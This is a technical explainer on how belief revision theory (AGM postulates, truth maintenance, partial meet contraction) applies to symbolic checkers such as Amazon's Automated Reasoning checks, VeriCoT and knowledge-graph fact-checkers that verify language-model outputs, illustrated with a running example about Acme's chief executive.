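# Belief revision for symbolic checkers of neural model outputs

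## What is a symbolic checker, and what does a contradiction tell it?

A symbolic checker is a program that tests the output of a neural model against stored facts and rules by formal inference. The neural model, usually a large language model, is called the generator. The stored facts and rules are called the knowledge base, and the checker takes them as given. Companies want checkers for tasks where a wrong answer has serious consequences. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of an airline whose chatbot helps staff apply the refund policy. If the chatbot wrongly tells them that a customer qualifies for a refund, the airline may face legal trouble. A checker with the policy as its knowledge base could catch the mistake before anyone acted on it.

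After a checker finds a contradiction, the contradiction still has to be resolved. The chatbot's answer and the stored policy cannot both be right, but the policy may be out of date, or whoever turned it into rules may have missed an exception. Belief revision, the theory of which beliefs to give up when they cannot all be true, addresses this problem directly. It took shape in philosophy, logic and computer science in the 1970s and 1980s.

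### Why check a neural model with logic?

An alternative to a symbolic checker is a second language model that judges the answer. It needs no hand-built rules, but it is prone to the same sort of error as the model it judges. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) compared the two approaches on numerical claims about company accounts, using Qwen3-30B's answers to 600 questions built from corporate filings. The language-model judge approved 87 wrong answers and 166 right ones, while the paper's symbolic checker approved no wrong answers and 304 right ones.

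Symbolic checkers are appealing partly for their accuracy, though a better judge model might close that gap, and partly because people can inspect and repeat their inferences. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) count a technique as formal only if it produces something that an independent tool could check. A chain of rule applications meets this criterion, but an attention map, which shows how strongly a neural network weighted each word of its input, does not. Someone who doubts a checker's verdict can go through the derivation line by line and find the premise to dispute. A judge model can also give reasons for its verdict when asked, but nothing guarantees that those reasons produced it.

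Much of the trouble with checkers comes from a limit on this repeatability. Hall and colleagues describe their checker's decision as deterministic once the facts and the calculation are fixed, but fixing them is a separate step, done partly by language models.

### From a sentence to a verdict

An answer from a generator usually contains several statements, so the checker first splits it into claims that it can test separately. A language model then usually translates each claim into a logical formula. An and colleagues describe Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial product of Amazon Web Services. It translates the sentence "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" into a premise (the visitor's funds are at least 50) and a conclusion (entry is allowed). The claim and the knowledge base must share a vocabulary so that the checker can compare them. In this product, language models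 also translate the policy document into rules, which human experts can then correct.

The formulas then go to a solver, most often an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginner's tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), compares these programs to calculators that work on symbols. The user enters a list of formulas, and the solver looks for values that make all of them true at once. The "theories", such as arithmetic, give symbols like "+" and "10" their normal meanings. In one of the tutorial's puzzles, Alice in 10 years will be twice as old as Bob is now, and Bob in 22 years will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver receives a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, and returns a = 18 and b = 14.

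The solver reports "sat", for satisfiable, if such values exist and "unsat" if none do. It reports "unknown" if the problem is too hard for its methods or takes longer than the time limit allows.

Two ideas from logic connect this to checking. A set of statements is *consistent* if all of them can be true together, which is what "sat" means. A set of statements *entails* another statement if that statement is true whenever all of them are. The solver tests only for consistency, but a simple trick makes it test for entailment too. To find out whether a knowledge base K entails a claim C, the checker gives the solver K together with the *negation* of C. If the result is "unsat", then no possible situation makes K true and C false, so C follows from K. Two queries therefore settle the matter:

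- K entails C if K together with not-C is unsatisfiable.
- K entails not-C if K together with C is unsatisfiable.

If K is consistent, at most one of these can hold. When neither does, the claim is compatible with the knowledge base but does not follow from it.

That last outcome is common and easy to mistake for one of the others. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay part of the price in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but then the senior discount shrinks to 25%. A 10% tax applies to everything the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that the money is not enough. Without credits the chatbot is right, since the total is $35.75. With $15 worth of credits, bought for $9, the total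 falls to $35.34 and the senior can get in. The rules therefore neither entail nor contradict the chatbot's claim, and the solver supplies both scenarios as evidence. An and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer, and both approved it.

### What the contradiction proves

Take a company called Acme. A checker's knowledge base holds a fact and two rules:

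- p: Dana is Acme's chief executive. This comes from a company register.
- r: Acme has one chief executive at a time. If q stands for "Lee is Acme's chief executive", this means not both p and q, or ¬(p ∧ q).
- p → s: if Dana is chief executive, then Dana may sign contracts for Acme. This applies to Dana a general rule that the chief executive may sign.

The first and last of these together imply s, which means that Dana may sign. Suppose a user then asks who runs Acme. The generator outputs "Lee", and the translation step produces the formula q.

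The solver receives the knowledge base together with q. All the formulas can hold only if p and q are both true, which r rules out. The solver therefore returns "unsat", which means that the knowledge base entails not-q. Many solvers can also return an *unsat core*, a subset of the formulas that is already inconsistent. Here the smallest core is p, r and q, and the signing rule plays no part in the conflict. Barrett and colleagues warn that solvers try to keep cores small but do not guarantee the smallest one.

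The solver has proved only that at least one of p, r and q is false. This does not show that the generator is wrong, because the three formulas rest on four assumptions, any of which may be false.

| Suspect | Assumption | How it might fail | Does s still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The register entry is right | Dana has left and the register lags behind | No |
| R | The rule is right | Acme has appointed Dana and Lee jointly | Yes |
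| G | The generator is right | The model has confused Acme with another firm | Yes |
| T | The translation is faithful | The generator wrote that Lee runs Acme's Canadian branch, and the formula lost the branch | Yes |

Each of the four assumptions may hold or fail, which makes sixteen combinations. The contradiction rules out only the one in which all four hold, leaving fifteen, including those in which several assumptions fail at once. The choice among them affects more than the conclusion about who runs Acme. If the checker drops the register entry, it also loses its grounds for concluding that Dana may sign contracts.

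Hall and colleagues name every constraint in their checker, so an unsat core lists the filing values, the formula and the claim that conflict. They describe this as "pinpointing the source of the error", but the core identifies only the conflict. In the Acme case, the core has three members, but there are four possible sources of error because q depends on both G and T. If q is false, the solver's output doesn't show whether the generator made a false statement or the translation garbled a true one.

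Suspect R also causes contradictions in practice. In a case study of one airline's refund policy, An and colleagues tested the correct answer that a passenger who was denied boarding could get a refund. The policy document first says that nobody gets a refund for a flight that operated without them, and only later lists the exceptions. The automatic translation turned both passages into rules without exceptions. Together, these rules made the passenger's situation logically impossible, so the checker reported a conflict that existed only in its own rules.

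Suspect T is the hardest to detect, because the solver receives only formulas, not the original sentence. Its guarantee therefore covers only the formula. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of a silent mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

Even specialists can write a formula that is weaker than what they meant. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for step-by-step reasoning, with a simplified example about Charlie, who was born in 2005. The checker adds a rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. According to the paper, the claim "Charlie is at most 15" in 2023 would contradict this rule. The claim is false of anyone born in 2005, but the rule only caps Charlie's age at 18. An age of 14 satisfies both the rule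 and the claim, so a solver would find no contradiction.

T can be tested separately. An and colleagues have three language models translate the same text and use the solver to compare the results. This catches an error by one model, but not a misreading that all three share. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead uses a fixed procedure, with no language model, to derive the readings that the sentence's grammar permits. A solver then tests whether the proposed formula is logically equivalent to one of them.

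### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker that misidentifies the source of a contradiction makes one of two mistakes. In a *false acceptance* it approves a wrong claim, and in a *false rejection* it rejects a correct one. One bad entry can cause both. Suppose Dana has left Acme and Lee has taken over, but the entry still names Dana. The checker will reject the generator's correct statement about Lee and approve the outdated claim about Dana if another generator repeats it.

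Designers usually care more about false acceptances. An and colleagues argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval does far more damage than a wrong refusal, which sends the answer back for revision or on to a person. They set their checker to approve a claim only when all three translations agree. In 1,689 test decisions it wrongly approved 10 statements, which they report as a soundness of 99.4%. It also withheld approval from 962 of 1,131 valid statements. Not all of those are strictly false rejections, because the checker also withholds approval when it finds neither entailment nor contradiction or cannot settle on a translation. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards withholding approval, and they also report the share of valid statements approved.

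In Hall and colleagues' results, a contradiction is strong evidence against an answer from Llama-3.1-8B but weak evidence against one from the much stronger GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 answered their 600 questions, the checker accepted 560 answers, all of them right. It rejected the other 40, of which 37 were right and only three were wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same checker rejected 510 answers, of which 50 were right.

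Hall and colleagues traced some of the false rejections to the checker misreading its inputs. In one case, its arithmetic was right, but it compared a correct figure for the 2025 financial year with facts for 2026.

### Two theories of what to give up

Early programs that reasoned from assumptions already had to choose which assertion to withdraw when they reached a contradiction. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) describes a crude method, in which the newest assertion reveals a contradiction and the earlier ones are withdrawn one at a time, starting with the most recent, until the contradiction is gone. In 1977 Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman, working on circuit analysis, had their program record what each conclusion depended on, so that it could go straight to the assertions behind a contradiction. Jon Doyle made this a separate module, called a truth maintenance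 system, in his master's thesis at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) dates to 1978. He published it in 1979. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version recorded the basic assumptions behind each conclusion. For Acme, such a record would show that s depends on p, and that the conflict over q involves P, R, G and T, provided that someone has entered all four as assumptions.

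The other theory came from philosophy and logic. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of postulates that any rational change of belief should satisfy, and the theory is called AGM after their initials. Shapiro gives two principles behind the postulates for choosing which belief to give up: lose as little information as possible, and where some beliefs are more entrenched than others, give up the least entrenched. If the checker gives up p, it also loses s, while giving up r or q loses nothing further. But a checker with reason to distrust the register could still rank p low in entrenchment.

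Truth maintenance and AGM theory complement each other, although Shapiro found that almost no publication in either tradition cited the other. Truth maintenance finds the beliefs that might be at fault, but Shapiro considered the choice among them "much less clear", and one system in Shapiro's overview simply shows the list to the user. AGM theory addresses that choice but offers little guidance on how to build a working program. Neither tradition has had much influence on the checking of public claims. Kekatos and colleagues, whose survey covers 121 works up to August 2026, found belief revision entirely absent from the fact-checking literature. Applying belief revision to a checker first requires a ranking of beliefs, and Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

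## What do existing systems do when they find a contradiction?

Belief revision has had little influence on the design of checkers. A checker's design determines in advance which statement it rejects when it finds a contradiction, usually the generator's claim. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) usually follows this pattern, but it also gives its operators some ways to correct the knowledge base.

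### How ARc builds its knowledge base

ARc, described by An and colleagues, works in two stages and completes the first before checking any answers. In that stage, the program splits a policy document into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one. Every variable has a type, such as a number or true/false, and a description in plain English. ARc then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and collects all the rules into a *policy model*, its knowledge base. ARc produced 1,467 rules from one 274-page document.

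People can then vet the rules, and an automatic check looks for contradictions between them. Experts can read the rules as formulas or in English generated from fixed templates, so no language model can distort them. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect. If a test fails, either a rule or the translation of the test may be wrong. ARc therefore also has the solver generate test cases directly from the rules. These involve no translation, so if an expert disagrees with the result, a rule must be wrong. In the Acme case, a test of this kind would rule out the generator (G) and the translation (T), leaving only the register entry (P) and the rule about having one chief executive (R).

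The second stage checks answers as they arrive. Three language models each translate the question and answer into a premise P, which states the facts the exchange takes for granted, and a conclusion C, which the answer asserts. ARc scores each pair by the share of the three translations that support it. A translation supports the pair if it entails "if P, then C" and does not contradict P. Without the second condition, a translation that contradicts P would support any conclusion, because a conditional with a false premise counts as true. If two models translate an answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the two versions score 2/3 and 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so neither version passes.

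### One conflict, two findings

ARc then compares the translation with the policy model, M, and reports a *finding*. It checks the possible findings in a fixed order and reports the first whose condition holds. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends a response to each finding.

| Finding | Condition | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limits | Shorten the text or simplify the policy |
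| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | Ask the user, or improve the descriptions of variables |
| NoTranslations | The text does not fit the policy's vocabulary | Add variables if the text is relevant |
| Impossible | M entails not-P | Look for a contradiction in the input, then in the policy |
| Invalid | M and P entail not-C | Block or rewrite the answer |
| Valid | M and P entail C | Send the answer to the user |
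| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor not-C | Add the missing conditions, ask the user, or send the answer with a caveat |

The test for Impossible has to come before the tests for Invalid and Valid because contradictory statements entail everything, so they would meet both of those conditions too. An answer that contains several claims gets the worst of their findings. AWS ranks TranslationAmbiguous as the worst finding, ahead of Impossible and Invalid.

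AWS's advice on what to suspect depends on whether ARc's finding is Invalid or Impossible. Suppose ARc's policy model holds p (Dana is Acme's chief executive) and r (Acme has one chief executive at a time). A user asks who runs Acme, and the chatbot answers "Lee". The conclusion is q, the statement that Lee is chief executive. The policy model entails not-q, so the finding is Invalid, and AWS advises blocking or rewriting the answer. Now suppose another user writes, "Lee runs Acme now. Can Lee sign contracts?" and the chatbot answers "Yes". Here q is part of the premise, so the finding is Impossible. AWS tells the operator to check the input for contradictions and, if there are none, to suspect the policy.

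The solver finds the same conflict between p, r and q in both exchanges, but the advice changes because q came from the user in one and from the generator in the other. Premises come mostly from users, so in effect a user's statement can count as evidence against the knowledge base, but a generator's answer cannot. This is reasonable when a passenger describes their own flight, since they know facts about it that the airline's policy document doesn't include. It is less reasonable when the question is who runs Acme, since the user may be repeating a rumor and the generator's answer may be based on this morning's announcement.

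Acme's register entry p also does not fit ARc well, because it is unconditional. AWS advises customers to write most rules as if-then statements, since an unconditional rule such as "the employee is eligible" makes every contrary premise impossible.

### How far can one trust an approval?

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA-logic, their extension of a set of questions about policy documents, with answers that hold only under certain conditions. They made wrong answers from right ones by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. This gave 563 question-answer pairs. They ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policy models that no human had vetted.

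The main measure, *soundness*, is the share of all decisions that do not approve an invalid statement. The false-positive rate is the share of invalid statements that the checker approves, recall is the share of valid statements that it approves, and precision is the share of approved statements that are valid.

| Method | Soundness | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
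| ARc, all three translations must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| One language-model judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 97.9% | 6.3% | 35.4% | 92.0% |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% | 92.7% |

Soundness scores make these methods look more reliable than they are. Only a third of the decisions concerned wrong statements, so a checker that approved everything would still score 67% on soundness. At its strictest setting, ARc approved 10 wrong statements and the single judge approved 35, mostly because ARc approved fewer statements overall, 179 against 435. About 6% of ARc's approvals were wrong, compared with 8% of the judge's.

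With only one translation, ARc's approvals on these unvetted policies were about as reliable as the judge's, so the solver alone gave no clear advantage. Requiring three translations to agree raised ARc's precision by about two points. When An and colleagues required three judges to agree, the judges' precision rose by less than half a point. This may be because the solver compares formulas exactly and can detect small differences between translations, while judges may reach the same verdict through different mistakes.

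ARc's low recall does little harm if the answers it withholds go to staff who know that the error may be in the checker. But someone who takes "Invalid" to mean "wrong" will discard correct answers.

### VeriCoT and the order of steps

VeriCoT, the checker for step-by-step reasoning by Feng and colleagues, has no standing knowledge base. It starts with an empty set of accepted statements and adds to the set as it works through the generator's reasoning. For each step, the published algorithm runs as follows:

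1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If repeated attempts fail, the program logs the step as *untranslatable* and goes on to the next one.
2. The solver tests whether the accepted statements entail the formula's negation. If they do, the program logs a *contradiction* and goes on without adding the step.
3. If the accepted statements entail the formula, the program adds it to them.
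4. If they entail neither the formula nor its negation, a language model looks for supporting premises in the question, the source document or common sense. The program discards any premise that is inconsistent with the accepted statements. If the step still does not follow, the program logs it as *ungrounded*.

This procedure never removes an accepted statement, so when a new statement conflicts with accepted ones, it always rejects the new one. The crude early method that Shapiro describes instead kept the newest assertion and withdrew older ones.

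VeriCoT's algorithm explicitly skips to the next step after a contradiction or a failed translation, but not after an ungrounded step. Its next line instead adds both the premises and the ungrounded step to the accepted statements. As written, the algorithm reports the step as an error and then uses it in later reasoning. This may be a mistake in the pseudocode rather than how the program behaves.

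If the program does work as printed, an early error can make a later, correct step look wrong. Suppose that a source document contains Acme's register entry and the rule that Acme has one chief executive at a time. A generator reasons:

1. Lee is Acme's chief executive.
2. Acme has one chief executive at a time.
3. According to the register, Dana is Acme's chief executive.

The set of accepted statements is empty at step 1, so q contradicts nothing. The document does not support q, so VeriCoT logs the step as ungrounded and adds it to the set. The document supports step 2, and VeriCoT adds that too. At step 3, q and r together entail not-p, so VeriCoT logs a contradiction against the one step that correctly reports who runs Acme. VeriCoT tests for contradictions before it searches for premises, so it never looks up the register entry that supports step 3. If the generator had named Dana first,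 VeriCoT would have logged the contradiction against the step naming Lee.

Even if VeriCoT drops ungrounded steps, a bad premise can still introduce an early error, because a language model supplies the premises. Feng and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether premises attributed to the source text came from it. It accepted 87% to 96% of them, depending on the dataset. This judge is optional during checking.

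One of the paper's examples shows how the order of steps can obscure a possible source of a contradiction. A generator was asked whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, could deliver drugs. It first stated that these pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), then concluded that large therapeutic molecules could pass through them. VeriCoT recorded a contradiction at the later step. Feng and colleagues present this as a subtle flaw in the reasoning, which it may be, but the contradiction also depends on a third statement, which the language model had added as common sense, that every large therapeutic polymer weighs more than 1,000 daltons. The solver's result would be the same if that premise were the false one.

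In another example, a puzzle about animals, one step in the generator's output was that the mouse eats the tiger and "no other eating relationships exist", although in the document the rabbit also eats the dog. VeriCoT correctly logged this step as ungrounded. The three remaining steps passed, but they would have passed in any case because the translation had turned each into a conditional of the form "if the mouse is big, and big things visit the rabbit, then the mouse visits the rabbit", which is true whatever the facts about the mouse.

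Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet generating the reasoning. ProofWriter contains small logic puzzles, BioASQ biomedical questions, and SARA questions about tax law. The pass rate is the share of reasoning chains in which every step passed. Precision is the share of those passing chains that reached the right final answer. The last column gives the share of all chains, passing or failing, that reached the right final answer.

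| Dataset | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy of all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing VeriCoT's check is strong evidence that an answer is right on ProofWriter, but it adds very little on BioASQ. About 86 of the 340 BioASQ chains passed, and the gain in precision amounts to two or three more right answers, which could easily be chance. The gain on SARA is larger but is based on only about 56 chains. These figures also don't measure how often VeriCoT attributes an error to the wrong step, because a chain can reach the right answer through wrong steps.

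VeriCoT depends heavily on the premises added during a check. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter and 0.6% on SARA. A language model therefore selects or supplies most of what VeriCoT treats as established. A reader can inspect these premises and reject a bad one, but VeriCoT has nowhere to save the correction for later checks.

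One logged error is enough for the whole chain to fail, so logging an error against the wrong step does not change the overall verdict. The misplacement matters when the log goes back to the generator as instructions for a second attempt, one of the uses Feng and colleagues propose.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Some fact-checkers use a *knowledge graph*, a large collection of facts stored as triples such as (Acme, chief executive, Dana). In one approach, a language model writes a short program that searches the graph for the triples needed to check a claim. A leading example is PGR, which Yuanzhen Hao and Desheng Wu published in 2025.

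A program that searches a knowledge graph for support for a claim may find none because the claim is false, the graph is incomplete, or the program queries the wrong relation. Kekatos and colleagues call the confusion between a missing fact and a false one the most persistent problem of meaning in this line of work. Knowledge graphs are usually incomplete, so the lack of a path between two entities is not evidence against a claim, yet fact-checkers routinely treat it as evidence. They then report a conflict even though nothing in the graph contradicts the claim.

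*DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which PGR rejected a true claim because a search failed. The claim was that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where one of the languages is French. PGR's program searched for Boogaard's place of birth and then for French among that place's languages. When the search failed, PGR returned "False". Li and colleagues blame the program's rigid syntax, which they say could not match the word "from" to the right relation. That explanation is puzzling, because the program as printed uses the same two relations that their own system later found in the graph.

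DARE, their alternative, replaces the program with one language model that performs three roles. A retriever collects the triples around each entity in the claim and keeps the relevant ones. A reasoner writes arguments for and against the claim and gives each side a score between 0 and 1. If the scores differ by at least 0.5, a controller compares the two arguments and chooses "Supported" or "Refuted". Otherwise, the retriever moves on to neighboring entities and the process repeats, for up to five rounds. For the Boogaard claim, the retriever found only the place of birth in the first round, and the scores were 0.55 for and 0.45 against. In the second round, it found that French is spoken in Canada, the scores moved to 0.95 and 0.10, and the verdict was "True".

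On FactKG, a benchmark of claims based on the DBpedia knowledge graph, DARE reached 88.1% accuracy with the small model Qwen3-8B, while PGR reached 86.8% with the much larger GPT-4o. DARE did better than PGR on four of the five types of claim, most clearly on negated ones (88.9% against 81.2%), and somewhat worse on claims that join several facts. When DARE's reasoner assessed the evidence from only one side instead of arguing both, accuracy fell to 63.2%, because the model was heavily biased towards "Supported".

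DARE considers the case for a claim before rejecting it, but never considers whether the graph itself might be wrong. Li and colleagues define the task as deciding whether the graph's facts support or contradict a claim, with no third outcome. A language model makes the final decision, so it is not a formal inference. DARE also keeps the highest score each side received in any round. If the reasoner misreads a triple and scores the case against the claim at 0.9, later evidence cannot lower that score, though it can raise the score for the claim.

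FactKG could not reward a system for doubting the graph, because its claims come from DBpedia and a high score means close agreement with DBpedia. If the graph still named Dana as Acme's chief executive, a fact-checker that noticed the outdated entry and accepted the true claim that Lee now holds the job would be marked wrong.

### Routes to a corrected knowledge base

PGR, DARE and VeriCoT only detect and report conflicts. ARc does the same while checking answers, so a contradiction doesn't change its rules automatically. Its operators can change the policy model between checks by editing a draft, while the deployed checker can go on using a fixed, numbered version.

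An Impossible finding on sensible input is the clearest reason to revise the rules. In An and colleagues' study of an airline's refund policy, these findings consistently pointed to subtle inconsistencies between rules, such as a missing exception for passengers who were denied boarding. When a language model automatically rewrote the answers, it turned 83% of the Invalid ones into Valid ones within five rounds, but none of the Impossible ones. This is consistent with a fault in the rules, since changing only the answer can't help if the rules exclude the user's situation.

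Correcting the airline's rules took several person-hours. On 62 test statements, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid statements that ARc approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test is small, and only about a third of the statements were new to the people who revised the rules, so the improvement on new statements may be smaller. The revised rules improved both figures, whereas requiring more agreement between translations had reduced wrong approvals but also lowered the share of valid statements approved.

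For other unexpected findings, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends that operators check the translation first, because most errors arise there and because rewriting a variable's description is faster and less risky than changing a rule. Operators should turn to the rules only if the translation is right. This is a simple ranking by entrenchment, although it is based partly on how fast and safe the repair is as well as on where the error probably lies.

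AWS's advice on conflicting rules shows what can go wrong without a theory of revision. In its example, one rule makes all full-time employees eligible for leave, and another excludes anyone who has worked for six months or less. These rules conflict for a full-time employee who started three months ago. AWS suggests merging them into a single rule that makes full-time employees with more than six months of service eligible. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the only rule that excluded anyone. If a chatbot then promises leave to a part-time employee after three months, the finding will be Satisfiable, whereas under the old rules it would have been Invalid. Adding the six-month condition to the first rule and keeping the second would resolve the conflict without losing the exclusion. AGM theory's principle of losing as little information as possible favors this repair.

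Since June 2026, ARc has been able to propose repairs itself. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduces a tool that finds the changes a policy needs to pass its failed tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a chatbot that tells a part-time employee with eight months' service that they qualify for parental leave. The expected result in the customer's test is Invalid, but the finding is Valid because the only relevant rule grants leave to anyone after six months. The tool compares the rules with the source document, drafts a change and runs all the saved tests against it. The customer sees which results would change and accepts or discards the proposal.

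This helps only if someone already suspects the rules are wrong. Suppose again that Lee has replaced Dana but Acme's register is out of date. A chatbot that names Lee gets an Invalid finding, and the operator follows AWS's advice and blocks the answer. The repair tool can't act until somebody writes a test with "Lee" as the expected answer. Even then, it will compare the knowledge base with its source, the register, which still names Dana. The customer can add an instruction that Lee has taken over, but AWS says the tool flags conflicts between instructions and the source document for the customer to review. ARc can show a person that the instruction and the register disagree, but it has no method for choosing between them.

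Correcting an entry also doesn't change earlier verdicts. Professional fact-checkers revise published verdicts by hand dozens of times a year, but Kekatos and colleagues found no formal method for doing so in the work they surveyed. ARc does produce the records such a method would need. Each Valid finding lists the rules that support it and the policy version they came from, and AWS recommends keeping this list for audits. After correcting a rule, an operator could search these records for every approval that relied on it, a task that truth maintenance systems were built to automate.

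## What do the AGM postulates require of a checker?

Existing checkers follow a fixed procedure when they find a contradiction. The AGM postulates only set conditions on the result, and several choices can meet them. A checker "believes" a statement only in the sense that its knowledge base contains or entails it.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard theory represents beliefs as a *belief set*, a set of statements that contains everything it entails. Cn(X) is the set of all statements that a set X entails. Acme's knowledge base lists p (Dana is chief executive), r (Dana and Lee are not both chief executive) and p → s (if Dana is chief executive, Dana may sign contracts). The matching belief set, K = Cn({p, r, p → s}), also contains s, ¬q (Lee is not chief executive) and infinitely many less useful consequences, such as "Dana may sign contracts or Lee is chief executive".

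AGM theory describes three operations on K:

- *Expansion*, K + α, adds a statement α and removes nothing. Formally, K + α = Cn(K ∪ {α}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ α, removes α, together with enough other statements that α no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K ∗ α, adds α and removes enough old statements to keep the result consistent.

Expansion has only one possible result, but contraction and revision involve a choice about what to remove. The *Levi identity*, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, turns the two choices into one by defining revision through contraction:

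K ∗ α = (K ÷ ¬α) + α

To accept the claim q that Lee is chief executive, the checker first gives up its belief ¬q (contraction) and then adds q (expansion). In the vocabulary of Amazon's ARc, the finding for q changes from Invalid to Satisfiable after the contraction, and then to Valid after the expansion. A checker could also stop after the contraction, when it no longer rejects q but has not accepted it.

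Delgrande and Schaub's *A Consistency-Based Approach for Belief Change* also gives the reverse definition, called the Harper identity: K ÷ α = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬α). When the checker stops believing α, it keeps only the beliefs it would still hold after revising by ¬α.

### The eight postulates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for revision and two supplementary ones, Superexpansion and Subexpansion.

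| Postulate | In symbols | What it means for a checker that revises by α |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ α = Cn(K ∗ α) | It believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If it accepts q and keeps r, it must also believe that Dana is not chief executive. |
| Success | α ∈ K ∗ α | It believes the claim. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ α ⊆ K + α | It believes nothing that does not follow from the claim and its old beliefs together. |
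| Vacuity | If ¬α ∉ K, then K ∗ α = K + α | If the claim contradicts nothing, it adds the claim and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K ∗ α is consistent if α is | It ends in contradiction only if the claim contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | If α and β are logically equivalent, then K ∗ α = K ∗ β | Two translations that mean the same have the same effect. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (α ∧ β) ⊆ (K ∗ α) + β | Revising by two claims at once yields nothing beyond what it would get by revising by α and then adding β. |
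| Subexpansion | If ¬β ∉ K ∗ α, then (K ∗ α) + β ⊆ K ∗ (α ∧ β) | If β is compatible with the result of accepting α, revising by both at once yields at least as much as revising by α and then adding β. |

Closure and Extensionality require little of a checker built on a solver, which can test for consequences on demand and treats equivalent formulas alike. The supplementary postulates matter more, because checkers split answers into separate claims. Suppose a generator states that Lee is chief executive and lives in Toronto, and the knowledge base has no information about where Lee lives. The checker can revise by the whole sentence, or revise by the job claim and then add the residence claim. The two postulates require the same result either way, so the checker can't treat the rule as wrong in one case and the register as wrong in the other. They impose no constraint when the later claim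 contradicts the result of accepting the earlier one, so they would not have prevented the order of steps from affecting the verdict in VeriCoT's published algorithm.

The postulates also put no limit on how much the checker may give up in a conflict. If α contradicts K, then K + α contains every statement in the language, because everything follows from a contradiction. Inclusion then holds trivially, and Vacuity does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation that satisfies the AGM postulates but keeps only the new statement and its consequences whenever that statement conflicts with K. Given the news about Lee, a checker that worked this way would delete the airline's refund policy, if it held that too. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed additional postulates, compatible with the original eight, that protect beliefs unrelated to the new statement.

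### Making room for Lee

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, introduced *partial meet contraction*, which constructs a contraction starting from the largest sets of beliefs that the checker could keep. The method is easiest to follow on a *belief base*, the finite list of statements that a checker stores. Acme's belief base is {p, r, p → s}.

To contract by ¬q, the checker looks for subsets of the base that do not entail ¬q but would do so if it put back anything it had left out. These subsets are called *remainders*. Since p and r together entail ¬q, no remainder can contain both. That leaves two:

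- {p, p → s}, which drops the rule about having one chief executive
- {r, p → s}, which drops the register entry

A *selection function* then picks the best remainder, or several if they tie. The checker keeps only what the selected remainders have in common, then adds q.

| Selected | Revised base | Who is chief executive? | Does s follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, p → s} | {p, p → s, q} | Dana and Lee | Yes |
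| {r, p → s} | {r, p → s, q} | Lee alone | No |
| Both | {p → s, q} | Lee, and perhaps Dana | No |

"No" means that the checker no longer has grounds for s, not that it believes Dana is barred from signing. So if a chatbot told a supplier that Dana could sign, the checker would report Satisfiable. The signing rule stays in every row because it plays no part in the conflict. For belief bases, the Relevance postulate guarantees this by letting the checker remove only statements that help to entail the unwanted one.

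The pair {p, r} is a *kernel*, a minimal set that entails ¬q. It is also the minimal unsat core of the original conflict, minus the claim. A more general method, *kernel contraction*, removes at least one member of every kernel. A designer could therefore build kernel contraction on the cores that solvers already return, provided the program finds all of them.

### Ranking the possibilities

The belief set K allows more options than the base does. If we consider only p, q and s, K describes a single scenario, in which Dana is chief executive, Lee is not, and Dana may sign. Lee is chief executive in four other scenarios, and the revised beliefs must fit at least one of them. The last column shows how many of the three statements change truth value.

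| Scenario | Entries in the base that it violates | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both are chief executive, and Dana may sign | r | 1 |
| Both are chief executive, and Dana may not sign | r, p → s | 2 |
| Lee alone is chief executive, and Dana may sign | p | 2 |
| Lee alone is chief executive, and Dana may not sign | p | 3 |

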